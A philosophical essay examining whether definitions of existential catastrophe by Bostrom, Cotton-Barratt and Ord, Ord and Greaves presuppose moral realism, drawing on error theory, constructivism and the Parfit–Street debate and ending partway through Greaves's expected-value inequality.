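# Whether existential catastrophe can be defined without assuming moral realism

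## The definitions in use and what moral realism is

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by ending humanity or by permanently confining it to a far worse future than it could have had. An existential risk is the chance of such an event. Philosophers and risk analysts use the two terms to compare threats such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, and to debate how much effort prevention deserves. Calling one future far worse than another involves judging how good each would be, and philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes such judgements true. Moral realists hold that some of them are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and anti-realists deny this. This raises the question of whether a definition of existential catastrophe works only if moral realism is true.

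### Why the definitions reach beyond extinction

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe would cover only human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves counts only premature extinction in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). She adds that it need not be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species or was replaced by successors with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling. Her best extinction-only definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

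An extinction-only definition still leaves out much of what worries people. Survivors of a nuclear war might live at subsistence level and never rebuild. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can feed. The case that has most shaped the definitions comes from *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015). A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades and the last humans die. Under an extinction-only definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though most of the damage came with the takeover, after which something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. Greaves points out that even people who doubt that extinction would be very bad are likely to want a concept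 that covers a permanent tyranny.

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives the definition that most later writers quote, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* still works from it. Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2002, defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, short of that, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Under this definition, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe because it permanently destroys that potential.

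Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes. The first is human extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets near technological maturity, Bostrom's term for the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly reach. The third is flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", meaning that it can achieve only a small part of the value it might have had and cannot correct the flaw. The fourth is subsequent ruination, in which humanity makes a good start but things later go permanently wrong.

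Cotton-Barratt and Ord found a problem with this definition. Suppose the regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If its arrival does not count as an existential catastrophe, the concept excludes the kind of event it was meant to cover. But if it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. They therefore treat potential as a matter of degree and define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction ...".

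The definition needs two ingredients. One is a value function V, which assigns a number to each possible future *f* according to how good it is by some standard. The other is a probability *p* for each future, and here Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind. Expected value is then the probability-weighted sum:

EV = Σ p(*f*) × V(*f*)

and the share that an event destroys is

(EV before − EV after) / EV before.

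An event is an existential catastrophe if the share of the future's value that is lost reaches some threshold, which the phrase "a large fraction" doesn't specify. Calculating a share also requires a zero point. Greaves sets this by measuring the value of humanity's future as the amount that immediate, painless extinction would destroy.

Suppose the future is worth 60 in expectation before the takeover. Afterwards there is a one in twenty chance of getting back to that position, and otherwise the future is worth nothing, so the expectation falls to 3. The takeover has destroyed 95 per cent of the expected value, which makes it an existential catastrophe despite the slight chance of escape. If that chance later disappears, the expectation drops from 3 to 0, and that is a second existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, the takeover still counts as one, and the recovery is what Cotton-Barratt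 and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, a sudden large gain in expected value.

The shortest and most recent of the three definitions comes from Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020), which calls an existential catastrophe "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord does not mean "humanity" to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*, as a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* makes clear. "Potential" means roughly what humanity's future could still amount to, and it has several readings. Ord deliberately leaves the loss threshold vague, requiring only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. The same post quotes Ord's point that if humanity could become far better than it is, locking in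 the present state of civilisation, say by giving up further technology for ever, would be an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may deprive the child of most of what its life could have been.

### Dystopias that people want

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He then sorts the dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum's topic page on dystopia gives examples.

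In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the world they have. The writer Scott Alexander gives the toy example of a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but the others would kill whoever stopped first. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the world as it is and impose it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people want the world as it is. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes Ord's examples, which include worlds that never recognise some serious injustice, worlds that permanently adopt a single fundamentalist religion, and worlds whose people replace themselves with machines that turn out to feel nothing.

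The victims of the electric-shock society and Orwell's Oceania would condemn those societies, so a definition could defer to the victims. This does not work for the desired kind of dystopia, such as the permanent religion, because its contented believers would say that all is well. Anyone who calls this a catastrophe must therefore use a standard other than the inhabitants' actual attitudes. That standard might come from people alive today, from what the inhabitants would think if they knew more, or from moral facts that hold regardless of both. A realist can appeal to such facts, but an anti-realist has to find the standard elsewhere and explain why it should govern people who do not share it.

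Bostrom raises the same difficulty about the people making the choice. He imagines that a perfectly reliable genie offers humanity any future it likes, and that everybody agrees on one. Even then, he sees a serious existential risk, because people might choose unwisely. The future that looked best to all of them at the time might turn out to be a terrible waste of what they could have had.

Moral theories also disagree about which worlds count as existential catastrophes. The EA Forum's page observes that a world where everyone permanently enjoyed the life of today's most privileged citizens might be a dystopia to a classical utilitarian, because worlds designed to produce as much happiness as possible would contain far more of it. Someone whose ethics centres on preventing suffering might not see a future of unfeeling machines as a catastrophe. These disagreements are about what is good,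 and they can arise between two realists or between two anti-realists.

### Moral realism and its rivals

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Its positions apply to claims about how good a future would be as well as to claims about right and wrong. Suppose somebody considers the world of contented believers and concludes, "This future would be terrible."

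A moral realist thinks that claim can be true in the way a claim about geology is true, independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this independence with a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1,000. The diamond would still be carbon if everyone believed it wasn't, but it would be worth more if everyone thought it was worth more. Realists think the badness of the terrible future is independent of opinion in the way the diamond's composition is.

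For a realist, the standard for judging a future, such as the truth that pain or frustrated desire counts against it, must be independent of minds, but the things the standard applies to can depend on them. A realist can say that pain makes a future bad even though only minds feel pain, and can even hold that nothing matters except people getting what they want.

Anti-realists reject the independent standard in different ways. Error theorists agree with realists that someone who says "this future would be terrible" is trying to state an independent fact, but they think the attempt fails because there are no such facts. The usual comparison is with an atheist's view of talk about God. "This future would be fine" fails for the same reason, so error theory gives no grounds for calling the world of believers good or bad.

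Subjectivists think such claims are often true and that somebody's attitudes make them true. On this view, "This future would be terrible" is true if the relevant person or group opposes that future, or would oppose it after learning and reflecting enough. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on whose attitudes count, and on whether it is their actual or improved attitudes that count.

Constructivists ground normative truths (truths about what to do or value) in reasoning, whereas subjectivists ground them in attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes constructivism as the view that no normative truth rests on facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) quote Sharon Street, a leading constructivist, who says the truth of a normative claim consists in its "being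 entailed from within the practical point of view". On this view, the future would be terrible if that judgment follows from the standpoint of an agent who values things, or from a suitable procedure of agreement. Schwartz and Velasco note that the standpoint might be one particular person's or that of any agent at all, a difference that will be important. Either way, agents can be wrong. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, writes that Street's theory is meant to allow for agents being mistaken about what is normatively true for them.

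Expressivists hold that someone who calls the future terrible is primarily expressing opposition to it, or a plan to avoid it, rather than describing anything. A. J. Ayer gave an early, blunt version of this view, comparing "Stealing money is wrong" to the words "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Later expressivists are subtler, and some of them, the quasi-realists, try to justify using the words "true" and "fact" for moral claims while keeping the view that these claims primarily express attitudes or plans.

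Philosophers disagree about what counts as moral realism. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, requires only that moral judgements purport to report facts and that some of them succeed. On this definition, someone who equates being valuable with being the object of a fully informed preference is a realist, and so are some relativists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) likewise treats independence from human thought as an extra commitment that only some accounts include, and reports an ongoing dispute over whether constructivists count as realists. The encyclopedia's entry on anti-realism calls the looser view minimal realism and the stricter one robust realism.

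From here on, "moral realism" means the robust view, and subjectivism and constructivism count as anti-realist. The choice is partly about labels, but the stricter usage keeps the question worth asking. Under the looser usage, any definition that measured futures by informed preferences would automatically assume moral realism, and the people most interested in doing without independent moral facts would count as realists.

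### Two questions that people run together

The standard definitions use words like "desirable" and "value", but this alone does not show that they presuppose objective values. Although a reader can often see whether a definition contains a value word, deciding whether that word needs moral realism requires an account of what makes the word apply. "Delicious" is a value word. Yet, to use an example of Sayre-McCord's, nobody can settle whether a dish is delicious without knowing whose tastes are at issue. Once that is known, we can find out whether the dish is delicious without assuming any deliciousness independent of tasters.

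According to Bostrom, whether something is a risk, and how serious a risk it is, depends on an evaluation, so one must first specify a standard. The standard could be a utility function that represents a particular agent's preferences, which Bostrom thinks is suitable for advising that agent. His article instead uses "an ethically warranted assignment of value", which he considers better suited to deciding what a society's priorities ought to be. The utility function requires only facts about what an agent prefers, which an anti-realist can accept. "Ethically warranted" sounds more like realism, but constructivists and many expressivists also use phrases like it, with their own accounts of what the warrant consists in.

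Cotton-Barratt and Ord, by contrast, write that "value" in their definition refers simply to "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". Taken literally, that is a subjectivist standard, though nothing else in their short paper suggests that they meant to take sides in metaethics. The wording also leaves open who "we" are. A desired dystopia may have lost nearly everything of value if "we" means only people alive today, but may have lost nothing if the word includes the dystopia's own inhabitants.

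## Finding the value judgement and asking whether it needs moral realism

Existential catastrophe can be defined without any value word. Greaves's extinction-only definition comes close, since its only possible value word is "premature", which could mean sooner than would be good. Bostrom removes that ambiguity from his own wording by stipulating that extinction is premature if it happens before humanity reaches technological maturity. He uses "intelligent" to mean only capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Definitions that cover more than extinction contain words that require a judgement about how good some future would be.

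| Definition | Value words | What one has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves, extinction only | none | nothing |
| Bostrom, short definition | "desirable" | which future developments would be good |
| Bostrom, flawed realization | "dismally" flawed | how much of the attainable value a mature civilisation achieves |
| Bostrom, subsequent ruination | "good" prospects, "ruination" | whether the prospects were good and then went bad |
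| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | "value" | how good each possible future would be |
| Ord | "potential" | depends on the reading |

### Bostrom's descriptive and normative classes

Bostrom says he defines human extinction and permanent stagnation by purely descriptive criteria. To find out whether humanity has permanently stagnated, one has to answer two hard questions about technology and history: how much productivity and control over nature is feasible, and whether humanity can still reach that level.

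Bostrom says plainly that flawed realization and subsequent ruination are normative categories. One of his examples of a flawed realization, like one of Ord's desired dystopias, is a world of machines that feel nothing. Two observers could agree on every fact about these machines and still disagree about whether the outcome is flawed, because one thinks a future is worthless if nobody is there to enjoy it and the other does not.

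Bostrom concludes that existential risk is a partly evaluative concept, like "democracy" or "efficient labor market". We can tell that a jar of sterile pebbles is not a democracy without any political philosophy, but whether a country is a democracy if it denies the vote to a large population of permanent foreign residents may depend on what political equality requires. Some existential catastrophes are also easy to recognize. Bostrom expects general agreement that it would be a dismal failure if a small population lived miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, surrounded by powerful technology that it did not use. That is still a value judgement, even if almost everyone would make it.

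The comparison with democracy is weak evidence against the idea that using value words commits us to moral realism. Political scientists classify states as democracies without settling any question in metaethics, but they might be relying on realist assumptions without noticing, or on a standard they happen to share.

Bostrom also made a value judgement when he chose the descriptive classes, but nobody has to repeat it to apply them. He singles out technological maturity because a mature civilisation could produce outcomes that would plausibly be very valuable, such as astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. He refers to intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens* because he sees no reason to think that the species boundary matches what we have reason to value. A reader who rejects both opinions can still work out which events fall into the two classes, and will get the same answers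 as Bostrom.

His fourfold scheme and his short definition can therefore classify the same outcome differently. Suppose that progress levels off permanently, somewhat above today's level. Under the fourfold scheme this is permanent stagnation, and so an existential catastrophe, however well people live. Under the short definition it is an existential catastrophe only if the development that humanity missed would have been desirable.

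Bostrom also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. One might prevent a worse one that was otherwise certain. For example, an asteroid might be sure to kill everyone next year unless a dictatorship takes power and deflects it, but the dictatorship then blocks all further technology for ever. The dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe on his scheme because it brings permanent stagnation, but humanity would be better off with it than without it.

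Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, however, the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, because it destroys no expected value. Humanity's prospects were worth almost nothing before the takeover and are worth slightly more after it. In ordinary cases, where the future has positive expected value beforehand, anything that meets their definition is bad in expectation by whatever standard supplies the values. Somebody who uses their definition therefore makes a value judgement every time, even about extinction, while somebody who uses Bostrom's can call extinction an existential catastrophe without making one.

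### Three readings of potential

Ord's definition has no obvious value word, but it must be about potential for something worth having. "Potential" can be purely descriptive, since an acorn has the potential to become an oak whether or not oaks are good. But humanity also has the potential to torture itself for a million years, and nobody would think it a catastrophe to lose that. Greaves examines three ways of making "potential for something worth having" precise.

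On one reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible. Greaves gives the analogy of someone who stays home from a party and so loses the chance of a lifelong relationship with a soulmate they would have met there. Potential in this sense can fall but never rise, because a future that has become impossible presumably stays impossible.

Greaves rejects this reading for two reasons. First, hardly anything ever becomes literally impossible. Even if humanity died out, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore it atom for atom, so the best possible future would be as good as before. Counting only realistic possibilities means judging them by their probability, and once probabilities come in, she argues, the natural measure is expected value. Second, a dictatorship of the kind that Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. The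 best possible future is still open, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential, although the concept of existential catastrophe should include such an event.

Another reading equates potential with the expected value of the future, assuming humanity follows the best possible course of action. This has some appeal, because we often judge a person's potential by what they could do if they tried. Greaves objects that many existential catastrophes are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act well in them. The people who run a permanent dictatorship are part of humanity, and they would give up power if everyone acted as well as possible. This reading therefore wouldn't count the dictatorship as a loss of potential.

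She accepts the remaining reading, which equates potential with expected value. Some invented figures show how the three readings differ. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100 and life under the dictatorship is worth nothing. Before the takeover, the chance of a flourishing future is 60 per cent, or 90 per cent if humanity acts as well as it can, and any other future is worth nothing. After the takeover, the chance of returning to the position before it is 1 per cent.

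| What "potential" means | Before | After | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best future still possible | 100 | 100 | none |
| Expected value | 60 | 0.6 | 99 per cent |
| Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can | 90 | 90 | none |

Greaves concludes that a definition in terms of potential, properly understood, is equivalent to one in terms of expected value.

All three readings need a value function to rank futures, though they treat probabilities differently. Identifying the best future still possible requires ranking the possible ones, and judging that the best has become drastically worse requires some measure of how much worse. The expected-value reading requires a number for every future with nonzero probability. The reading that assumes good conduct needs those numbers too, along with a view about which course of action is best.

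Changing the value function can reverse the verdict while every fact stays the same. Suppose a supporter of the dictatorship thinks its rule is worth 100 and a free future is worth nothing. Before the takeover there was a 60 per cent chance of a free future, so by that standard the expected value of the future was at most 40. Afterwards it is about 99, which makes the takeover an existential eucatastrophe.

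*Democratising Risk*, by Cremer and Kemp, criticises how heavily the concept has come to depend on value. It describes the field's dominant approach as techno-utopian and notes that this approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value rather than by human extinction.

### The argument from value words to realism

It is a short way from here to the thought that only a moral realist can use these definitions. The argument goes like this:

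1. To classify an event as an existential catastrophe, one has to judge how good or bad certain futures would be.
2. That judgement requires a standard.
3. Only a standard that is independent of what anyone thinks or wants can make the judgement true.
4. So anyone who classifies an event as an existential catastrophe presupposes moral realism.

Step 1 is correct for every definition in use except the purely descriptive ones. Bostrom insists on step 2, but he allows an agent's preferences to serve as the standard, and those depend on what someone wants. The first two steps don't rule out such a standard.

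The argument therefore depends on step 3. Calling a dish delicious also requires a standard, but somebody's tastes can supply it. If the argument works for futures but not for food, judging a future must differ from judging a dish in a way that makes step 3 true. Subjectivists, constructivists and expressivists deny that there is such a difference, or at least that it makes step 3 true.

Kahane, in *If Nothing Matters*, sets out a closely related argument for nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad and that nobody has reason to do anything:

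1. Nothing matters objectively.
2. For something to matter just is for it to matter objectively.
3. So nothing matters.

Realists such as Parfit accept the premise that mattering is objective but reject the premise that nothing matters objectively. Most anti-realists accept the second premise and reject the first. An error theorist about all value accepts both, and so must conclude that nothing matters. Kahane notes that few philosophers explicitly endorse both premises, although there are powerful, independent arguments for each.

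Step 3 of the argument about existential catastrophe is a claim about language, because it concerns what it would take for a value judgement to be true. The premise that to matter is to matter objectively is also a claim of this kind, unlike the premise that nothing matters objectively, which is about the world. Step 3 could therefore be correct even if there are no objective values.

This means the conclusion in step 4 is weaker than it looks. One can define a word without believing that it applies to anything. Someone who thinks there are no witches can still say that a witch is a person with magical powers. In the same way, an error theorist can define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys most of the future's expected value, and then add that there are no such events because there is no such thing as value. So even if step 3 is true, existential catastrophe can be defined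 without assuming moral realism. But the claim that some event, such as a permanent dictatorship, really is an existential catastrophe would require realism. That is still a serious result, because people who write about existential risk want to talk about actual dangers.

Kahane doubts that we can reject a theory of language on the grounds that a permanent global tyranny would obviously be a catastrophe and the theory implies otherwise. Evidence that value words are about objective value is evidence about concepts, whereas "some things matter" is not a conceptual claim, and it is unclear how being sure of it could outweigh what we know about the meaning of the words. Error theorists are also not sure that anything matters, and they offer explanations of why other people are.

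### Mackie's error theory

The best-known case for something like step 3 comes from J. L. Mackie, who introduced the term "error theory" in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). In *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, Berker (2019) sets out the argument as most philosophers understand it, using moral obligation as the example. The argument is that a moral obligation is by definition objectively prescriptive, but nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive, so there are no moral obligations, just as there are no witches. Philosophers disagree about whether "objectively prescriptive" means that an obligation would by its nature motivate people or give them a reason to act.

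If the same is true of "desirable" and "value", Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition would apply to nothing, because no value function would be correct. Treating every future as worth zero would not help, since the share lost would then be zero divided by zero. Bostrom's short definition would still apply to premature extinction, which it mentions separately from the loss of desirable development. His classes of extinction and permanent stagnation would also still apply. But the world of unfeeling machines would no longer count as an existential catastrophe, and neither would a permanent tyranny that had reached technological maturity, so error theory would undo much of what the broader definitions were meant to achieve.

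The scope of error theory also matters because, as Kahane points out, some error theorists limit their view to morality. The standard definitions do not contain the word "moral", so these theorists could read "desirable" as desirable from the standpoint of people's own interests, and the definitions would still have plenty to apply to. This solution is not open to someone who reads Bostrom's "ethically warranted" evaluation as a moral one, or who thinks, as some realists do, that even claims about a person's interests are about objective reasons.

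There is also some doubt about whether Mackie held the view he is known for. Berker argues that he denied only that values are objective, not that they exist. By Berker's count, Mackie writes 46 times in his opening chapter that there are no objective values and 14 times that there are no objective moral values, but never that there are no moral values. Mackie also called his position "moral subjectivism", which would be a baffling name for the view that nothing is right or wrong. Later in the book he defends his own theory of right and wrong. Gilbert Harman joked that this was like proving that God does not exist and then considering whether He is wise and loving. On Berker's interpretation the two parts of the book are consistent, because Mackie thought that people make morality and then have to decide what it should contain.

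Berker acknowledges that this interpretation goes against nearly every published discussion of Mackie. But the counting is good evidence, since it would be odd for a writer as careful as Mackie to avoid stating his main thesis in its simplest form. The position is also worth considering whether or not Mackie held it. Perhaps people who call a future terrible wrongly assume that some objective fact makes it so, but the future may still be terrible by a standard that depends on human concerns. Similarly, someone who believed that the sky was a solid dome was wrong about what the sky is, but could still be right that it was blue. On this position, ordinary speakers do assume objectivity, and step 3 is false.

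### Parfit and Street on whether anything would matter

Derek Parfit, a moral realist, defends step 3. He begins with a story told by R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher who thought that moral judgements do not describe facts. A young Swiss guest of Hare's had been reading Camus and announced in despair that nothing matters. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for. They agreed that people use it to express concern, so one can always ask whose concern it expresses. The guest himself was concerned about many things.

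In *Normativity*, Parfit objects that there is a use of "matters" that Hare does not understand. In this use, "suffering matters" is a claim about suffering, and it is true in a strong sense whether or not the speaker cares about suffering. Parfit calls such truths irreducibly normative, because nobody can restate them as facts about psychology or anything else in the natural world. His examples are the badness of suffering and the reason someone in a burning building has for jumping. He admits he cannot say what makes suffering bad, but he does not think this counts against his view. We cannot explain necessity in terms of what happens to be the case either, and we still accept that some truths are necessary.

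Hare argued that this talk of strong truth adds nothing. He compared a world with objective values built into its fabric to one in which those values have been annihilated but people go on caring about the same things, and he could see no difference between the two. Parfit answers that one of these worlds is inconceivable, because if suffering is bad, it is bad in every possible world, just as 5 plus 3 is 8 in every possible world. In a passage reproduced on the quotation page *J. L. Mackie*, Mackie granted that people might go on valuing things in the same way, but he thought the worlds would still differ, because only one of them would contain something that backs up some of their concerns.

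According to *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2018), a review in the journal *Philosophy in Review*, Parfit later argued that nothing would really matter if either expressivism or naturalistic realism, the view that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, were true. If he is right, an expressivist can dislike the prospect of permanent tyranny as much as anyone, but cannot truthfully say that it would matter in the sense Parfit thinks important.

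Parfit's conclusion goes further than step 3, because it also applies to realists who think that value is an objective natural property and therefore have a standard independent of what anyone thinks or wants. Anyone who relies on Parfit to show that the definitions presuppose moral realism must accept that the definitions presuppose one contested form of it, and that many realists could not use them either.

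Parfit's point about language also doesn't establish what step 3 requires. His reply to Hare is that "matters" has *a* use on which it refers to irreducibly normative truths. Even if it does, someone defining a technical term can choose another use, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do when they explain "value" in terms of what we care about and want. Parfit could still say that a catastrophe in that sense would not really matter, but he would then be objecting that the definition picks out the wrong thing, not that it picks out nothing.

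In *Does Anything Really Matter?*, Sepielli reviews a 2017 collection of essays on Parfit, edited by Peter Singer, which includes a reply from Sharon Street. Street accuses Parfit of conflating the claim that there are normative truths, and that we have some idea of what they are, with the claim that these truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes. She accepts the first claim and denies only the second. Her constructivism directly challenges step 3 because it offers a way for value judgements to be true, and for people to get them wrong, without an independent standard.

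Street's more famous argument, in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value* (2006), is aimed at realism itself. Street starts from the premise that evolution has shaped what we value, and asks how that influence relates to the independent truths that realists believe in. If there is no relation, our values could come near the truth only by a remarkable coincidence. If realists reply that natural selection favoured ancestors who could detect the truth about value, they are making a scientific claim, and it is a worse explanation than the simpler one that certain attitudes helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. Anti-realists do not face this problem, since they do not think our values have to match anything independent of us.

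Sepielli reports that Parfit answered Street by arguing that evolution has made us reliable, and that this argument relied on moral beliefs of the kind in question. Street finds this unacceptable because it assumes what she asked him to show. Another contributor, Richard Chappell, advises realists to refuse her demand and draw on all their beliefs, including their moral ones. Sepielli is not convinced. We can explain why our senses are reliable about ordinary objects, and we would trust them less if we could not, so he asks why ethics should be exempt.

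If the dilemma works, it is a problem for any realist who wants to identify existential catastrophes, because there might be an independent truth about which futures are good that we have no means of discovering. But the dilemma does not refute step 3. Someone who accepted both the dilemma and step 3 could become an error theorist and conclude that nothing is good or bad. Avoiding that conclusion also requires Street's positive claim that truths about value can depend on the attitudes of agents.

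Sepielli describes Parfit as seeing only two possibilities, his own kind of realism and something that amounts to nihilism. Larry Temkin, another contributor to the collection, thinks there are many positions in between, and gives examples in which values depend on minds, hold only for some people, or could have been different. Parfit might call these values too weak to count, but we could still use a standard that is weak in his sense to distinguish a permanent tyranny from a flourishing future.

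### What an error theorist can do with the term

Some readers will accept step 3, reject realism and become error theorists. They then face the now-what problem of what to do with moral judgements if all of them are false. The abstract of *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem* lists five answers. Abolitionists would give up moral judgements, and conservationists would keep them. Fictionalists would replace them with attitudes like those we take to a story. Revisionary expressivists would replace them with attitudes such as desires, and revisionary naturalists with beliefs about non-moral facts.

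For existential catastrophe, abolition means dropping the term. Error theorists could still talk about human extinction, the permanent loss of technology or a government that nobody can remove, and want very much to prevent them. But they would have no single name for the group and no obvious principle for adding new members to it, since what united the group was how much value each event would destroy.

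A fictionalist would keep the term and use it as if there were correct values, as people do when they discuss what Sherlock Holmes would have done. This might help people coordinate and keep the long term in mind. But an error theorist about all value has trouble recommending it. On the kind of nihilism that Kahane describes, nothing has even instrumental value and nobody has reason to do anything, so nobody would have reason to adopt the fiction, even if it got them what they want. Error theorists who reject only moral claims can still say that the fiction serves people's interests. But they would have to decide whose fiction to use, because a supporter of the dictatorship could tell a story in which a free future is the catastrophe.

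The last option is to redefine the term so that "value" stands for something that does exist, such as what some group of people wants. *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem* argues that replacing moral judgements with desires or non-moral beliefs is not a real alternative to abolition, because anyone who does so has already given up moral judgements. This objection is serious for "right" and "wrong", which people have used for thousands of years and whose ordinary meaning they may not want to lose. It is weaker for "existential catastrophe", a technical term that is only a few decades old and that philosophers have already redefined several times. An error theorist who redefines it can agree with a subjectivist about which events it covers, even if they disagree about what ordinary people mean by "good". Both must then answer the question Hare put to his guest and say whose concerns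 the definition refers to.

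## Setting tests for a definition, with a worked case

It would be easier to decide whose concerns a definition of existential catastrophe should refer to if we knew what the definition has to achieve. A good one should:

1. cover the cases that people who use the term agree on, such as early extinction and permanent tyranny;
2. make it possible to call a future a mistake even if everybody wants it, or explain why nobody can do so;
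3. let people with different values use it without talking past each other;
4. give verdicts that nobody can change merely by altering people's attitudes;
5. not presuppose moral realism.

### Why each test is wanted

Bostrom introduced the term to talk about events like early extinction and permanent tyranny, so a definition should include them. It should also exclude events that hardly anyone would call catastrophes. Greaves imagines that helping someone across the road changes which people are later born, and so leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. If an existential catastrophe were any event that in fact deprives humanity of most of the value of its future, helping the pedestrian would be one. Greaves finds this only "arguably a little strange", since nobody could have foreseen the outcome and refusing to help might equally have led to disaster. But it is one reason to define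 the term by expected value, which such an act barely changes.

The requirement about universally wanted futures is disputed. Bostrom's story of the genie and Ord's desired dystopias both assume that everyone could want the wrong thing. In *Existential Risks FAQ*, Bostrom (2013) compares an existential catastrophe that humanity survives to life in prison or severe brain damage. Prisoners usually want to get out, but someone with severe brain damage may be content, even though their family thinks something terrible has happened to them. If a whole civilisation can suffer such a loss, its contentment doesn't show that nothing has gone wrong.

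Other people think a free choice settles the matter. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the future could be, describes a view it calls easygoing liberalism. People who hold it care mainly that everyone gets to live the life they want, and don't much mind what anyone chooses. They think material abundance and individual freedom are basically enough to achieve most of what the future could offer. Forethought concludes that this is probably wrong, because a world that everyone approved of could still have serious flaws. Its people might mistreat digital minds, for example, or its population might be far too small. An easygoing liberal can agree that mistreating digital minds is a flaw, since those minds may have wants of their own, but need not agree that a contented population is too small.

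It also matters what a free choice is supposed to settle. People might be entitled to choose a future, so that nobody else may stop them, even if it is much worse than another they could have had. Bostrom gives some weight to collective choice, saying in a note that humanity would ideally acquire the means of collective euthanasia for the fairly unlikely case that it decided, after long and careful deliberation, that a quick end was preferable. But he thinks this might be a benefit only if people were first wise enough not to use it in error, so he evidently believes that even such a decision could be wrong.

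Since this dispute is unresolved, the test allows either answer. A definition fails only if it rules out universal mistakes without explaining why, perhaps because its author never considered whose wishes it counts.

People with different values talk past each other when each measures the future by their own standard without saying so. If one says a future would be an existential catastrophe and another says it would not, both may be right, like two people in different cities who disagree on the telephone about whether it is raining. Cremer and Kemp argue that defining existential risk by lost value invariably ties the field to a particular group's values, although its researchers often speak of humanity as a whole. Greaves doubts that any choice of wording would end such disagreements. Either people agree on which events are existential catastrophes and disagree about how bad those events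 are, or they agree on how bad existential catastrophes are and disagree about which events qualify. She does not think either is clearly better for discussion. A definition can still make it obvious which of these disagreements people are having.

The test about altering attitudes rules out definitions that judge a future only by the attitudes of the people living in it. Under such a definition, one could avert an existential catastrophe by making people like it. Forethought suggests that people might one day engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with circumstances that are "tragically mediocre". Bostrom hopes that humanity will become far more capable without corrupting its values, and if possible while improving them. Nobody could tell corruption from improvement by a standard that changed along with the values, since people could approve of each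 new set of values once they held it.

Greaves makes a similar point about probabilities. A bad day or a tingle in the little finger might make someone far more pessimistic about humanity's prospects, but that would not make either an existential catastrophe.

The test includes the word "merely" because attitudes are part of what a future contains, so making people happier with their lives may improve the future simply by adding happiness to it. The test also applies only once people have chosen a standard. A stricter test would require the same verdict whatever attitudes anyone had ever had. Only a standard independent of attitudes could pass, so adopting that test would decide the argument in the realist's favour by stipulation.

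In a forum discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper, one commenter says that a definition based on extinction does not depend on anyone's state of mind, but that with expected value "it's all in the eye of the beholder". The second claim goes too far, because two readers with opposite attitudes can apply the same written value function and get the same result.

The requirement not to presuppose moral realism does not assume that realism is false. Some people who want to prevent existential catastrophes are anti-realists, and they need to be able to say what they are trying to prevent. Even an error theorist can define the term, so anti-realists must also be able to apply the definition to actual dangers, including at least the agreed cases. Ideally, realists could use the same wording. A realist who thinks humanity might care about the wrong things could not accept Cotton-Barratt and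 Ord's explanation of value if it literally equates value with whatever we care about.

### Greaves's inequality

Greaves turns the idea of losing a large fraction of expected value into an exact condition. An event is an existential catastrophe if the expected value it destroys is more than a set share of what immediate, painless extinction would destroy. In symbols, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

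EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X))

EV is the expected value of the future as things stand, and EV(C) is its expected value if C happens. X is immediate, painless extinction. The loss threshold, α, is a number below 1.

Both sides of the inequality are built from differences in expected value, so adding the same amount to the value of every future makes no difference, and neither does changing the units. We can therefore set the value of immediate extinction at 0, which simplifies the condition to

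EV(C) < (1 − α) × EV

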